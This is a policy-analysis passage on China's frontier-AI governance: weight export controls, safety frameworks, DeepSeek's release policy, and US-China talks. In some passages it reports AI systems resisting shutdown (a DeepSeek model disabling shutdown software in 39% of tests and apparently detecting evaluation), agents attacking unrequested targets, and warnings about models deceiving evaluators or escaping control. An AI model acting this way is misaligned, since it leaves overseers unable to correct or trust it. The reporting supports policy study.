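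Legal experts had already gone further at a roundtable in May, where they proposed a tiered system for open-source AI, according to a summary in a journal of the Supreme People's Court. Basic tools would need a simple filing and more advanced ones a security review, while the most sensitive frontier models could be barred from public release or kept for domestic use. This would amount to a licensing system for model weights, but the government has not adopted it.

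The government's actual proposal, on 16 October, was milder. The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and the Ministry of Science and Technology published *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), or Announcement 48. It would add 40 technologies to the catalogue of those that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. Of these, 23 concern AI, covering large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. Jincheng Tongda & Neal, a Beijing law firm, counts six AI items in the prohibited category and 17 in the restricted one.

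The draft restricts the core technology of a large model, including its weights, source code and architecture, if the model took at least 10<sup>26</sup> floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) to train, has at least two trillion parameters, or has a "global leading" level of capability. "Global leading" means ranking in the world's top ten, and ChinaTalk points out that a model might qualify through a narrow ranking, such as the number of requests it handles. By ChinaTalk's count on 20 October, no released Chinese model had crossed the computing threshold, and the largest had used about a fifth of it. Only four had two trillion parameters or more. That number should grow, because Alibaba announced plans in September for models with five to ten trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

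Some of the items the draft prohibits from export clearly relate to safety, such as technology for AI that generates and mutates malicious code. Technology for finding software vulnerabilities would need an export licence. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) lists other prohibited items that concern secrets, namely models trained on the most sensitive national data and agents that serve critical infrastructure, defence or core government work. A model trained on the next category down, "important data", would need a licence unless such data made up at most 0.1% of its training data and the developer met further conditions.

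The way in which technology leaves the country matters as much as what it can do. In the ministry's answers to reporters, which the Chinese technology site ITHome reprinted, the rules for restricted models differ as follows:

| Route abroad | Treatment in the October draft |
| --- | --- |
| Use through an app, a website or a programming interface (API) | Outside the export controls |
| Weights already public | Outside the export controls |
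| New open-source release | Covered, with an automatic licence |
| Installation on the Chinese company's own cloud abroad | Covered, with an automatic licence possible |
| Other installation on servers abroad | Covered, with a licence required |

A foreigner could therefore use a powerful Chinese model over the internet without a licence, and a company could publish the same model's weights with an automatic one. The ministry says open-source exports should be able to go ahead almost as soon as the company reports them. Only prohibited items would be refused outright. Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety, encourage open-source* quotes the ministry on keeping AI under human control, and the spokesperson may well have been sincere, but an automatic licence gives officials little time to decide that a model is too dangerous to publish.

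The proposal was open for comment until 15 November, and two days later Jincheng Tongda & Neal still described the list as a draft. But a registration requirement took effect immediately and applies until the revised catalogue comes into force. Companies must register with MOFCOM before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use there or let a foreigner take control of its owner. ChinaTalk found no precedent for such interim registration in earlier revisions and thinks Beijing is collecting data to decide what to license.

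DeepSeek and MiniMax completed their registrations within a week. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account run by the state broadcaster, reported the registrations, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国官媒：DeepSeek和MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记*. MiniMax confirmed that it had registered the open release and overseas licensing of some recent and forthcoming models. Exame's *DeepSeek e MiniMax concluem registro para exportar IA* (2026) noted that the state-media report did not identify model versions or destination countries.

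Registration is a separate procedure from licensing, so the coverage that called this an approval overstated its significance. A company mainly reports the exporter, recipient, destination, purpose and expected price of the technology, and Announcement 48 does not mention safety tests. ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026) notes that people abroad were already using DeepSeek's models. The registrations show that two leading developers comply promptly when they only have to file a form, but not what would happen if MOFCOM refused permission.

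The companies also helped shape the rules. The ministries began work on the revision in the first half of the year and consulted leading firms, according to the state-media account in UDN's *DeepSeek和MiniMax 完成AI模型出海登記*. Two Beijing lawyers quoted there compared the October text with a draft from some months earlier and found that it now reflected several of the companies' requests. Such consultation is normal in most countries, and it suggests that the Chinese state does more than issue orders to its companies.

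Beijing has reasons to regulate open weights lightly. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, describes openness as China's chosen strategy, in which free models attract users, whose work improves the models and attracts more users. Developers had built over 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face alone. A general ban on publishing weights would give up that advantage.

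### Safety Framework 3.0

China's fullest official statement on the dangers of frontier models is the AI Safety Governance Framework, whose version 3.0 appeared on 14 September 2026. The national standards committee for cybersecurity, TC260, prepared it under the CAC's supervision. According to Arab48, an Arabic-language news site, the framework warns that models may acquire permissions or outside resources without authorisation, bypass safeguards, deceive their evaluators and hide their capabilities. It also discusses agents that can use networks, run programs and handle files. If such an agent is poorly monitored or poorly isolated, its errors can lead to real-world actions.

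These are much the same worries that OpenAI and Anthropic describe. Chinese officials do not need persuading that a model might deceive its testers, which removes one possible obstacle to talks. But the framework is guidance, so a developer would not break the law simply by ignoring it. *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*, a Reuters report carried by The Indian Express, cites the research firm SemiAnalysis's finding that the framework imposes no mandatory duties linked to a model's capability.

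Such guidance can later become law. The Carnegie Endowment found that version 2.0, from 2025, drew on many of China's leading experts on AI policy and standards, and on companies including Alibaba and Huawei. Carnegie expected it to serve as a technical reference and perhaps as a foundation for policy. A foreign government can reasonably take version 3.0 as a sign of what Beijing might require in a few years, but cannot yet count on any company following it.

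### Ministries and local governments

No single Chinese agency is in charge of frontier AI. The Cyberspace Administration supervises AI services offered to the public and their content. The Ministry of Commerce regulates exports, and the National Development and Reform Commission handles planning and some security reviews of investment. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology promotes the industry and collects reports of software vulnerabilities, and the science ministry helps oversee research ethics. An international promise to test models before release would involve most of these agencies, but none would clearly be responsible for it. Beijing could assign the job to one agency, but that would create a new power, which other ministries might resist.

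The association that China presents abroad as its AI safety institute was not set up to test frontier models independently at home, according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025). Its network structure let the government avoid choosing a winner among existing institutions, which is politically convenient, but somebody has to be responsible when a test goes badly.

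Local governments complicate central control. Central ministries write the export catalogue, but a company applies for a licence to the commerce department of its province or city, as ByteDance did in Beijing in 2020 when the United States was trying to force a sale of TikTok. These local governments also want their AI companies to succeed. Central leaders have urged them to put AI to use faster, and several local governments own shares in developers. An official in Hangzhou who delayed a local company's model would be holding back a firm that his city had helped to build. The central government can overrule him, but only if it learns of his decision.

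The centre's priorities also shift. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes a cycle since 2017 in which leaders loosen control when they think China is technologically weak and tighten it when they feel strong. By mid-2025 the two usual signals conflicted, because DeepSeek's success had raised Beijing's confidence while the economy remained poor. The new export controls seem to reflect that confidence, while the automatic licences suggest that Beijing still wants growth. How strictly regulators would enforce a safety promise in 2028 may depend on whether confidence or concern about growth prevails by then.

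### What companies decide for themselves

Where the law sets no rules, Chinese developers rely on voluntary commitments. In December 2024, seventeen of them, including DeepSeek, signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. They promised to have people attack their models to look for severe threats and to be transparent about their frontier systems. The Carnegie Endowment likened these commitments closely to the pledges other developers had made in Seoul.

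They have not published much since. The Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, released an index in December 2025 in which DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud had no public safety framework, according to Asia Financial's *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test*. All three received some form of D overall, though no company did better than a C. The same month DeepSeek released its v3.2 model without mentioning safety tests in the accompanying documents. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* described the model as probably too weak to be dangerous, but called skipping the tests, if DeepSeek did skip them, extremely irresponsible.

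According to a widely repeated figure, 3.6% of Chinese models have published safety results. The figure comes from a SemiAnalysis report that Reuters covered in October 2026. The firm searched the model cards, release notes and technical reports of 857 releases by nine Chinese companies between 2021 and 15 September 2026, looking for a specific safety result tied to a specific model. It found one for 31 releases, and for nine of those the result was available at or before launch.

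The figure is narrower than it sounds. SemiAnalysis counted each size and version of a model separately, and did not credit a smaller model with the results of the flagship it came from, as Arab48 explains. A company that tests one model thoroughly and releases it in ten sizes would score one in ten. The count also includes 116 research models and goes back to 2021, when hardly any developer anywhere published such results. The report gave no comparable figure for American companies. SemiAnalysis itself warned that the lack of a published result does not prove that no test was run. A more reliable and more worrying finding is that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public tests for all three of cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks.

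Chinese AI companies may well be testing more than they publish. DIGITIMES relays a South China Morning Post report that DeepSeek had quietly completed an evaluation of frontier risks. It says companies keep quiet to avoid damaging market confidence, because the authorities are alert to AI threats. American developers have the opposite incentive, because publishing a risk report can help them raise money. If this explanation is right, strong state control makes Chinese companies less open, possibly even with the state.

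Organizations outside the AI companies also test models. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, invited companies to register their models for safety assessments in the summer of 2026, with certificates for the results (ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* translated the announcement). In October, Fangcun AI, a Beijing group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, tested a DeepSeek model, V4.1 Flash, through the public API. After a warning that shutdown was imminent, the model disabled the software meant to shut it down in 39% of tests, but in only 2% when its instructions told it to allow the shutdown, as The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* reported. Fangcun added that the model often seemed to detect that it was being tested. These tests required no state power, since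 anyone with an account could have run them, and they came too late to affect the model's release.

DeepSeek published a much more detailed policy in December 2026. It covers four risk areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological harm, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control. The company places a model on one of three levels separately in each area, so a model could be harmless in biology and on the highest level for hacking. ITHome's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* sets out the levels:

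- L1: the model is less capable than the strongest existing open-weights model. DeepSeek may offer it as a service and publish the weights.
- L2: it equals or exceeds the strongest open-weights model but is short of the global frontier. DeepSeek must analyse it against the company's red lines, reduce the risks and obtain explicit approval before release. To publish the weights it must also test the model without safeguards and consider releasing it in stages.
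- L3: it is at or beyond the global frontier. DeepSeek may not publish the weights unless it can show, and record internally, a sufficient margin between the remaining risk and its red lines.

Open-weight models should be tested without safeguards, since downloaders can leave out the filters. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's policy treats downloadable models and online services separately for this reason. DeepSeek, which did the most to make open weights popular, has now said in writing that it might withhold some of its weights.

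The levels depend on what other companies do. Suppose DeepSeek has a model on L2 for cyberattacks and a competitor then publishes one that is slightly better at hacking. DeepSeek's model drops to L1, and the company may release it without the extra analysis, even though the model is no less dangerous. This makes some sense, since withholding a model does little good when a more dangerous one is already free to download. But if every developer followed the same rule, each release could loosen the requirements for the next.

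DeepSeek also seems to judge its own compliance. Reports of the policy mention "explicit approval" at L2 without naming an outside body that gives it, and the record at L3 is internal. According to Actualno, the red lines are based mainly on expert judgment and on an international discussion that has only begun. Still, the policy fits poorly with the simplest picture of Chinese state control, because in early December 2026 the most detailed public rule on when DeepSeek should withhold a dangerous model's weights was DeepSeek's own.

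Other companies have acted without such a document. Alibaba and Tencent have released advanced models with reduced ability to carry out cyberattacks, Actualno reports. Moonshot began a review after researchers got its Kimi models to explain how to carry out assassinations and make biological weapons, according to Mint. Regulators may have privately encouraged any of these steps.

### Could Beijing enforce three likely commitments?

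If China promised other governments that its developers would report serious AI incidents, its existing rules would already come close to requiring this. Since November 2025, CAC rules have required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents, usually within four hours and within one hour for critical infrastructure. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers thought that binding rules on incident reporting and labelling gave Chinese firms stronger baseline accountability in some respects than Western ones. The reporting rules suit incidents such as a hospital's network going down, but they fit less well when a laboratory's AI agent escapes during a test and does damage abroad, or is caught before it does any. Gong Ke has called for mandatory incident reporting, so he too seems to find the present duties insufficient.

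Beijing has punished an AI developer for reporting to it too late, though the case concerned ordinary software. In 2021 Alibaba's cloud division discovered a severe flaw in Log4j, a program used across much of the internet, and told the American foundation that maintains it before telling China's industry ministry. The ministry suspended the company for six months from a partnership on sharing threat information. No comparable case involving an AI system that escaped control is publicly known. Extending the reporting duty to AI incidents looks like a modest change, and China could probably make it faster than the United States could pass a law. Officials would still have to learn of incidents that a company had strong reasons to hide, and the state, not the company, would decide whether to tell Washington.

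If Beijing promised to withhold the weights of dangerous models, it would rely on the export catalogue to do so. It used the catalogue similarly in 2020, when it added algorithms to the list while the first Trump administration was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business. ByteDance then needed a licence to hand over its recommendation algorithm. The October draft would bring the weights of large models into the same system. But so far the government has not publicly used the system to stop an open release on safety grounds, and the releases went ahead after both known registrations. To keep the promise, Beijing would have to move dangerous models into the prohibited category or make an exception to the automatic licence. The ministries have the legal power to do either. They would also need a better test for danger than parameter count, because a small model trained for hacking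 could do more harm than a huge one that writes advertising.

Timing matters more for this commitment than for any other, because no agreement China later signs can undo a model's release. ChinaTalk notes that companies have an incentive to publish large models before the catalogue becomes final, since the controls exempt technology that is already public.

Halting a training run is the hardest of the three. The Interim Measures don't cover models that aren't offered to the public, and the export rules apply only when technology leaves the country. Rules on research ethics from 2023 cover some AI development and let an ethics committee suspend a project, but the committee usually belongs to the institution doing the research. The government could surely find the authority to stop a run in Article 59 of the National Security Law of 2015, which provides for security reviews of key technologies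 and other major activities that may affect national security. It could also stop a run by phoning the company or having the electricity cut off.

Beijing is not publicly known to have stopped a training run because the model might be dangerous. A secret order might never become public, so the lack of known cases is weaker evidence that none have occurred than it would be in the United States, where somebody would probably sue.

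The nearest precedent is the central government's 2021 order to end bitcoin mining, which, like AI training, fills warehouses with computers and uses a great deal of power. Provinces that had welcomed the miners shut them down within weeks. Researchers at the University of Cambridge estimated that China's share of the world's mining fell from nearly half to almost nothing that summer. By the autumn it was back at about a fifth, because some miners had continued in secret. Training a frontier model is harder to hide, since it usually needs many thousands of scarce chips working closely together, and only a few companies can attempt it. Beijing could probably stop a training run it knew about. But no known Chinese rule requires developers to tell the government before a large run begins, so officials might first hear of it when the model was finished.

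## Why Beijing joins some AI safety talks and rejects others

In September 2026 China's Foreign Ministry rejected a call by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, for a worldwide slowdown in the improvement of frontier models, and complained of fearmongering. Less than two weeks later, in Washington, Xi accepted another American proposal, for the Super Intelligence Dialogue and the incident channel. If a government joins an agreement only when it expects to gain (premise 4), we should be able to learn something about what Beijing wants from the differences between the two proposals.

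Anyone can find a gain after the fact for whatever a government did, so the premise is meaningful only if it rules something out. Here it implies that Beijing would refuse a limit that kept China in second place, unless the added safety or some other benefit made up for that.

### Amodei's proposal and the reply

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down: AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He used "pacing" to mean that companies would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and that outside evaluators would confirm they had.

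Amodei's plan has three steps. First, companies would let outside evaluators work inside them. Then companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, the democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible". Amodei said the steps need not come strictly in that order, but if they did, the democracies would settle the standards before China had any say.

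In the essay, Amodei also argued for keeping China behind. The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026) quotes his warning that a Chinese lead would "pose grave danger for the United States and the world". He wanted to keep the limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* adds that he backed stronger protection against model theft and measures against unauthorised copying. Yet he also said that pacing AI development globally would require China's cooperation.

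Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, replied two days later that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, and that all parties should work together. Global Times, a state newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI. Neither Guo nor the newspaper claimed that frontier AI was safe. On the day Guo spoke, China published version 3.0 of its safety framework, which also covers recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher quoted in The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026), sees more common ground between Amodei and the Chinese government than people might assume.

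Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia told The Guardian that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies. He called AI a "core sovereignty capability". A country whose factories and army ran on foreign models could lose access to them through a decision made abroad, and China has already lost access to the best American chips that way. China's latest Five-Year Plan also makes adopting AI one of its main development strategies, so a limit on AI would cut into the government's economic plans.

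Chinese critics can understand Anthropic's argument and still be suspicious of the company. Fudan University published an analysis of an Anthropic proposal for a conditional pause, which correctly noted that one company stopping alone would achieve much less and that both the United States and China would have to take part. The analysis also described Anthropic's early construction of an "AI safety narrative" as part of the company's long-term positioning. Anthropic does have a commercial interest, since it competes with Chinese developers and would benefit from measures against copying, but that doesn't make its warnings wrong.

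This episode is limited evidence about Beijing, because Amodei speaks for a company, not the US government, and Trump played down the calls for a slowdown the day after the essay appeared. The United States is not publicly known to have officially offered Beijing a mutual slowdown, so nobody can be very confident that Beijing would refuse one.

### What Beijing could gain from talking

China's minister of state security published an essay on AI on the same Saturday as Amodei. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that he named six principal risks, including a threat to the security of the political regime. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) reports that he called for faster work on "a system for preventing and managing AI security risks". He also accused "certain nations",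 meaning the United States, of using their advantages in AI to hinder innovation elsewhere. Because his job is to protect the regime, he had reason to want AI controlled, but he also had reason to distrust American proposals for controlling it.

Regime security is a strong motive for rules at home, but a less consistent one for international talks. If the Party fears that chatbots will spread subversive ideas, it can tighten its own content rules, and Washington would be unlikely to help with that. Talks are more useful against dangers from abroad. Chinese leaders have warned about foreign entities with advanced AI, and version 3.0 of the framework addresses cybersecurity threats from frontier models. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in China, so Chinese companies can't openly use the strongest American models to find flaws in their own software before an attacker does.

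The incident channel fits this worry. The agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on OpenAI's models, and a similar accident could hit a Chinese hospital or bank. Since the United States has the more capable models, Beijing might reasonably expect to receive more warnings than it would have to send, at least for now.

Xi's insistence on human control, which he repeated at the White House in September, probably has a similar source. A party that demands control over the army, the press and large companies has an obvious reason to dislike a machine that nobody commands. But while the principle stays general, it would not force Alibaba to cancel a product or the Chinese military to give up a weapon, so Xi's support for it is weak evidence that he would accept a rule that did.

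Another motive is China's standing in world politics. In July 2026 Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai with a speech on building a "just and equitable" system of AI governance, according to *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world* (Ng and Chan, 2026) quotes his call for a "symphony of global cooperation". He wants a governance framework with the Global South (roughly, the poorer countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America) and presents China to them as a pioneer of open-source AI. These countries are likely to be receptive because China gives its models away.

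This ambition is not always a reason for China to make a deal with Washington. A foreign ministry spokeswoman, Mao Ning, said in June that AI was not "the exclusive domain of major countries", according to Xinhua's *AI not monopoly of major countries or arena of confrontation* (2026). An agreement in which the United States and China set limits for frontier models would give China equal rank, but it would also be the kind of exclusive arrangement that Mao Ning criticised. The September dialogue mostly avoids this problem because it makes no decisions for other countries.

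Relief from American chip controls looks like the most tangible benefit Beijing could seek, but it was nearly absent from the September summit. The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026) reports that the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, had taken all national security export controls "off the table". China's list of results did not mention them either. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution found this strange because Xi had regularly raised the controls with Biden. He attributes the change to Beijing's growing confidence in its own chips. The research firm TrendForce expects Chinese suppliers to take nearly 80% of China's AI server market in 2026, with the foreign share falling from 34% to 21%.

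Chinese chipmakers' large share of their home market suggests that Beijing now has less need to offer promises about AI safety in exchange for relief from existing export controls. It doesn't show that their chips are as good as Nvidia's, since American law and Chinese policy both keep Nvidia's best products out. But Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, said in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* that China needed to stop the "spiral of additional export controls" and that Trump was Xi's best option for doing so. If she is right, friendly talks about AI may be worth holding for the sake of the relationship with Trump, whatever the officials discuss.

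### The arithmetic of being behind

A country that is behind in AI has different reasons to accept limits than a country that is ahead. In the latest comparison, from Tom's Hardware, the best American model scored 65 and the best Chinese model 47, a gap of perhaps nine months. The underlying index measures how released models perform on tests. It leaves out unreleased models, chip supply, and how widely companies and armies use AI.

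The lag is the time since the best American model had the score that the best Chinese model has now. An 18-point gap and a nine-month lag imply that models improve by about two points a month. Purely for illustration, the table below assumes that this pace would continue in both countries without an agreement, and that a slowdown would halve it. In the last row, a chip shortage also holds Chinese developers to three-quarters of the slower pace.

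| Situation | American score | Chinese score | Gap in points | Lag in months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At the start | 65 | 47 | 18 | 9 |
| After a year, nobody slows down | 89 | 71 | 18 | 9 |
| After a year, both slow down | 77 | 59 | 18 | 15 |
| After a year, only the United States slows down | 77 | 71 | 6 | 6 |
| After a year, both slow down and China is short of chips | 77 | 56 | 21 | 16.5 |

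Real scores don't rise in straight lines, but the direction of each effect should be the same. If both countries halve their pace, the gap in points stays the same but the lag in months grows, because each point takes twice as long to gain. An equal slowdown is therefore not quite neutral, since a Chinese planner counting the months until China catches up would expect a longer wait.

By this calculation, Beijing would benefit most if the United States alone slowed down. The early steps of Amodei's plan would come close to that, since companies in democracies would slow down before China had agreed to anything. Kumari (2026) explains in *AI slow down* that Amodei accepts that the size of the American lead limits how much the democracies can slow down, and he would use chip controls to protect that lead while they do. The measures that would make a slowdown acceptable to Washington are thus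 the ones that Beijing regards as containment, and some analysts already see the controls as a slowdown that the United States has forced on China alone.

Two complications make the table less reliable. First, Chinese developers learn much from American ones, and ChinaTalk estimated that their lag would roughly double if they could not follow closely. A slower American frontier would therefore slow Chinese progress too, and China would gain less from American restraint than the fourth row implies. Second, the last row assumes that the chip shortage would limit Chinese developers more than the agreed pace would. If the pace were low enough for them to keep up with the chips they have, the shortage would not widen the gap during the agreement. It would still matter when the agreement ended, because American developers could speed up again much faster.

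The table also leaves out the reason for slowing down. A government that thought an uncontrolled AI system could cause a catastrophe might accept staying behind to reduce that risk. Chinese officials take some of these risks seriously enough to write guidance about them, but the Chinese experts who spoke in Hong Kong in early December still opposed a general slowdown. Apparently, Beijing either doesn't think the danger justifies giving up its effort to catch up or doesn't trust the United States to slow down with it.

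Anthropic also worries about the narrow gap between American and Chinese AI, which the former official Chris McGuire sees as an obstacle to cooperation. Its policy paper on AI leadership in 2028 argues that tighter chip controls and action against copying could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months, and that such a lead would help efforts to engage Chinese experts on safety. If China had no hope of catching up, it might accept a limit, or it might conclude that the United States had only ever used talks to keep it behind, and spend more on its own chips. China's response to the 2022 chip controls looks more like the second reaction.

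Commentators disagree about how much the United States needs a large lead in AI. Amodei argued in 2025 that even if the two countries' models were equally good, China could put more talent and money into military uses and, with its industrial base, take a commanding lead. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* disputes the assumption that near-equal models would let China win on adoption, citing research on China's "diffusion deficit", its weakness in spreading new technology through the economy. If that research still applies, Washington could accept a narrower lead and offer Beijing better terms.

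### The November chip rule and the copying dispute

On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened its controls to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that the rule requires licences for shipping such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States. The rule took effect on the day of the meeting.

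China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. The Foreign Ministry called the rule a typical case of economic coercion, according to Head Topics' *トランプ氏と習氏、AI分野での協力誇示 それでも突きつけられる厳しい現実*, a Japanese report. China could retaliate by using its near-monopoly on rare earths and other minerals that the technology industry needs. It had suspended a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but the suspension was due to expire in late November.

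Xi said only that the two sides should manage their differences constructively. The Chinese account of the meeting did not mention chips, and it promised more cooperation on AI. So the rule did not stop Beijing from endorsing the talks, which is some evidence that it expects to gain from them even without relief on chips. But endorsing talks commits Beijing to little. The rule would be a much bigger obstacle to a proposal to cap training, because Chinese negotiators could fairly ask why they should limit how they use their chips while Washington is still reducing how many they can get.

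Bessent leads the American side of the AI dialogue, and in November he said he was frustrated by the Commerce Department's delays in restricting exports of certain Nvidia chips to China. His Treasury also helped draft the latest curbs. Wanting a warning channel is compatible with wanting tighter chip controls, but the Chinese officials he meets have to assume that a friendly session on AI safety may be followed a week later by a new restriction.

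The copying dispute has lasted longer. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which gives the new model some of the stronger one's abilities at a fraction of the cost. Chhabra (2025), who works for Anthropic, told a Senate committee that Chinese laboratories were doing this to American models to make up for their shortage of computing power. In April 2026, the White House accused China of taking American laboratories' intellectual property "on an industrial scale". *China urges US to abandon bias following AI IP claims* (Zhou, 2026) reported Guo Jiakun's response that there was no evidence for this. In September, days before Amodei's essay, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency called Chinese developers' distillation efforts "aggressive, malicious" in a joint advisory.

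Companies can publish little evidence of distillation without revealing how they detect it, so outsiders have trouble judging its scale. But the accusation harms the talks even if it is exaggerated. Bessent hoped that the two sides would exchange methods for testing models, but a detailed test of a dangerous ability may reveal how to produce it. American officials who believe that Chinese developers are copying everything they can reach will want to share less. Triolo similarly told VOA that the incident channel's durability would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

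If Chinese developers depend on training their models on the outputs of American ones to keep pace, strict rules against this practice, known as distillation, could set China back more than a modest slowdown would. American negotiators who add such rules to a safety agreement should expect Beijing to demand more in return.

### Whether Washington expects to gain

The arithmetic suggests that the United States should welcome an equal slowdown if both sides kept to it, because its lead in points would survive and its lead in months would grow. Trump nevertheless rejects the idea. "Whoever wins AI, wins", he said after Amodei's essay, and days before Xi's visit he dismissed fears of human extinction from AI as a "hoax". A president who thinks the danger is imaginary sees only the costs of slowing down, such as lost revenue and growth. Even one who took the danger seriously might worry that China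 would secretly carry on, which is the outcome in the fourth row of the table.

Trump is also unwilling to make concessions in return for Chinese restraint. According to VOA, he has made clear that he does not want to share the American lead with China. Greer kept security controls out of the September talks, which excluded what may be Washington's most valuable concession. In November Trump told Fox News that China might be allowed to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips after two or three years, when newer chips had overtaken them. That offer would preserve the American lead, and he did not tie it to AI safety.

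Washington did accept the dialogue and the incident channel, neither of which limited US companies. Premise 4 fits both governments' behavior so far, but it has been tested only on agreements that required them to give up almost nothing.

Americans who want more restraint at home do not necessarily want to make it easier for China to join. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei welcomed the new channel and asked the United States to pursue coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". The Democrats, who won both houses of Congress in November, also want tighter technology controls. They may have more political room to tighten them now that Jensen Huang, a leading advocate of selling American chips to China, has resigned as head of Nvidia. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) links his resignation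 to a scandal over an alleged Chinese spy. Chinese officials have denied that Beijing tried to use him to obtain secrets.

### Whether central control makes Beijing's willingness steadier

Xi's AI diplomacy has been steadier than Trump's in its general aims, as one might expect of a leader who faces no competitive election and no independent legislature. Since 2023, Chinese officials have called in much the same words for broad international governance, a larger voice for developing countries and human control of AI. Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment told The Guardian that Chinese regulation has developed iteratively, from a register of algorithms in 2022 to this year's attention to what AI systems do as well as what they say.

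Particular talks have been much less secure. In August 2022, days after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, Nancy Pelosi, visited Taiwan, Beijing cancelled several military dialogues and suspended climate talks. In July 2024 it suspended consultations on nuclear arms control over American arms sales to Taiwan, eight months after the first round. Because the same leadership controls every channel, it can close one to punish the United States over an unrelated dispute, as it did in both cases, and neither China's courts nor its parliament is likely to object.

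American reversals more often follow elections. The United States left the Paris climate agreement under Trump, rejoined under Biden and began to leave again on the day Trump returned to office. That day he also revoked Biden's executive order on AI, which had required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. Other countries know when the next American election will be, but a new chip rule or an arms sale to Taiwan could prompt a Chinese reversal at any time.

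Refusing to talk during a dispute matters less for an exchange of testing methods, which can wait, than for the incident channel, which the two governments would need most then. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, Beijing declined the Pentagon's request for a call between the two defence ministers.

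## Whether China's promises could be believed and checked

Washington might not notice a broken Chinese promise about an AI model for months, because most of the evidence would be inside a company's data centre. Other governments therefore need to know how likely a Chinese promise is to fail, and whether they would find out if it did. Chinese officials need to know the same about American promises.

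### Two ways a promise can fail

Suppose a government promises that its companies will test dangerous models before release. The government may later break the promise itself, for example by telling a company to skip the tests and keep quiet. Call the chance of this *d*. If the government does try to keep its word, a company may still skip the tests against the government's will. Call the chance of this *e*. A company can defy the government only while the government is trying to keep the promise, so the total chance of failure is

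*d* + (1 − *d*)*e*

The following numbers are invented and only show how the formula behaves. If a government has a tight hold on its companies, with *d* = 0.2 and *e* = 0.1, the chance that its promise fails is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28. If another government is less likely to cheat but has a weaker hold on its companies, with *d* = 0.1 and *e* = 0.3, the chance is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.37. The government with tight control is the better partner, although it is twice as likely to cheat. It would remain the better partner until its *d* reached 0.3.

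State control lowers *e*, but it isn't evidence that *d* is low. Even if every Chinese company obeyed every order, the chance of failure would still be *d*, so Beijing can't earn much trust by showing how quickly Alibaba obeys orders. Tight control might even raise *d*, since a government can cheat more easily when a quiet instruction is enough and no company will take it to court.

China's *e* may also be higher than its reputation suggests, because *e* covers every developer the promise applies to. If six companies each had an independent 5% chance of breaking the promise, the chance that at least one would break it would be 1 − 0.95<sup>6</sup>, or about 26%.

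From abroad, a company defying its government can look the same as a government breaking its promise. If a Chinese laboratory broke an agreement, few foreign officials would believe that it had acted alone, even if it had. An American president could more plausibly blame a disobedient company, even after quietly encouraging the violation.

### The price of being caught

A government has a reason to keep a promise if

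gain from breaking it < chance of detection × loss if detected

With a gain of 10 and a loss of 40 (invented numbers again), cheating is no longer worthwhile once the chance of detection exceeds 25%. The loss depends on what other countries would do. If they would only complain, even certain detection might not deter cheating. Verification can therefore lower *d* only if other countries are willing to act on the findings.

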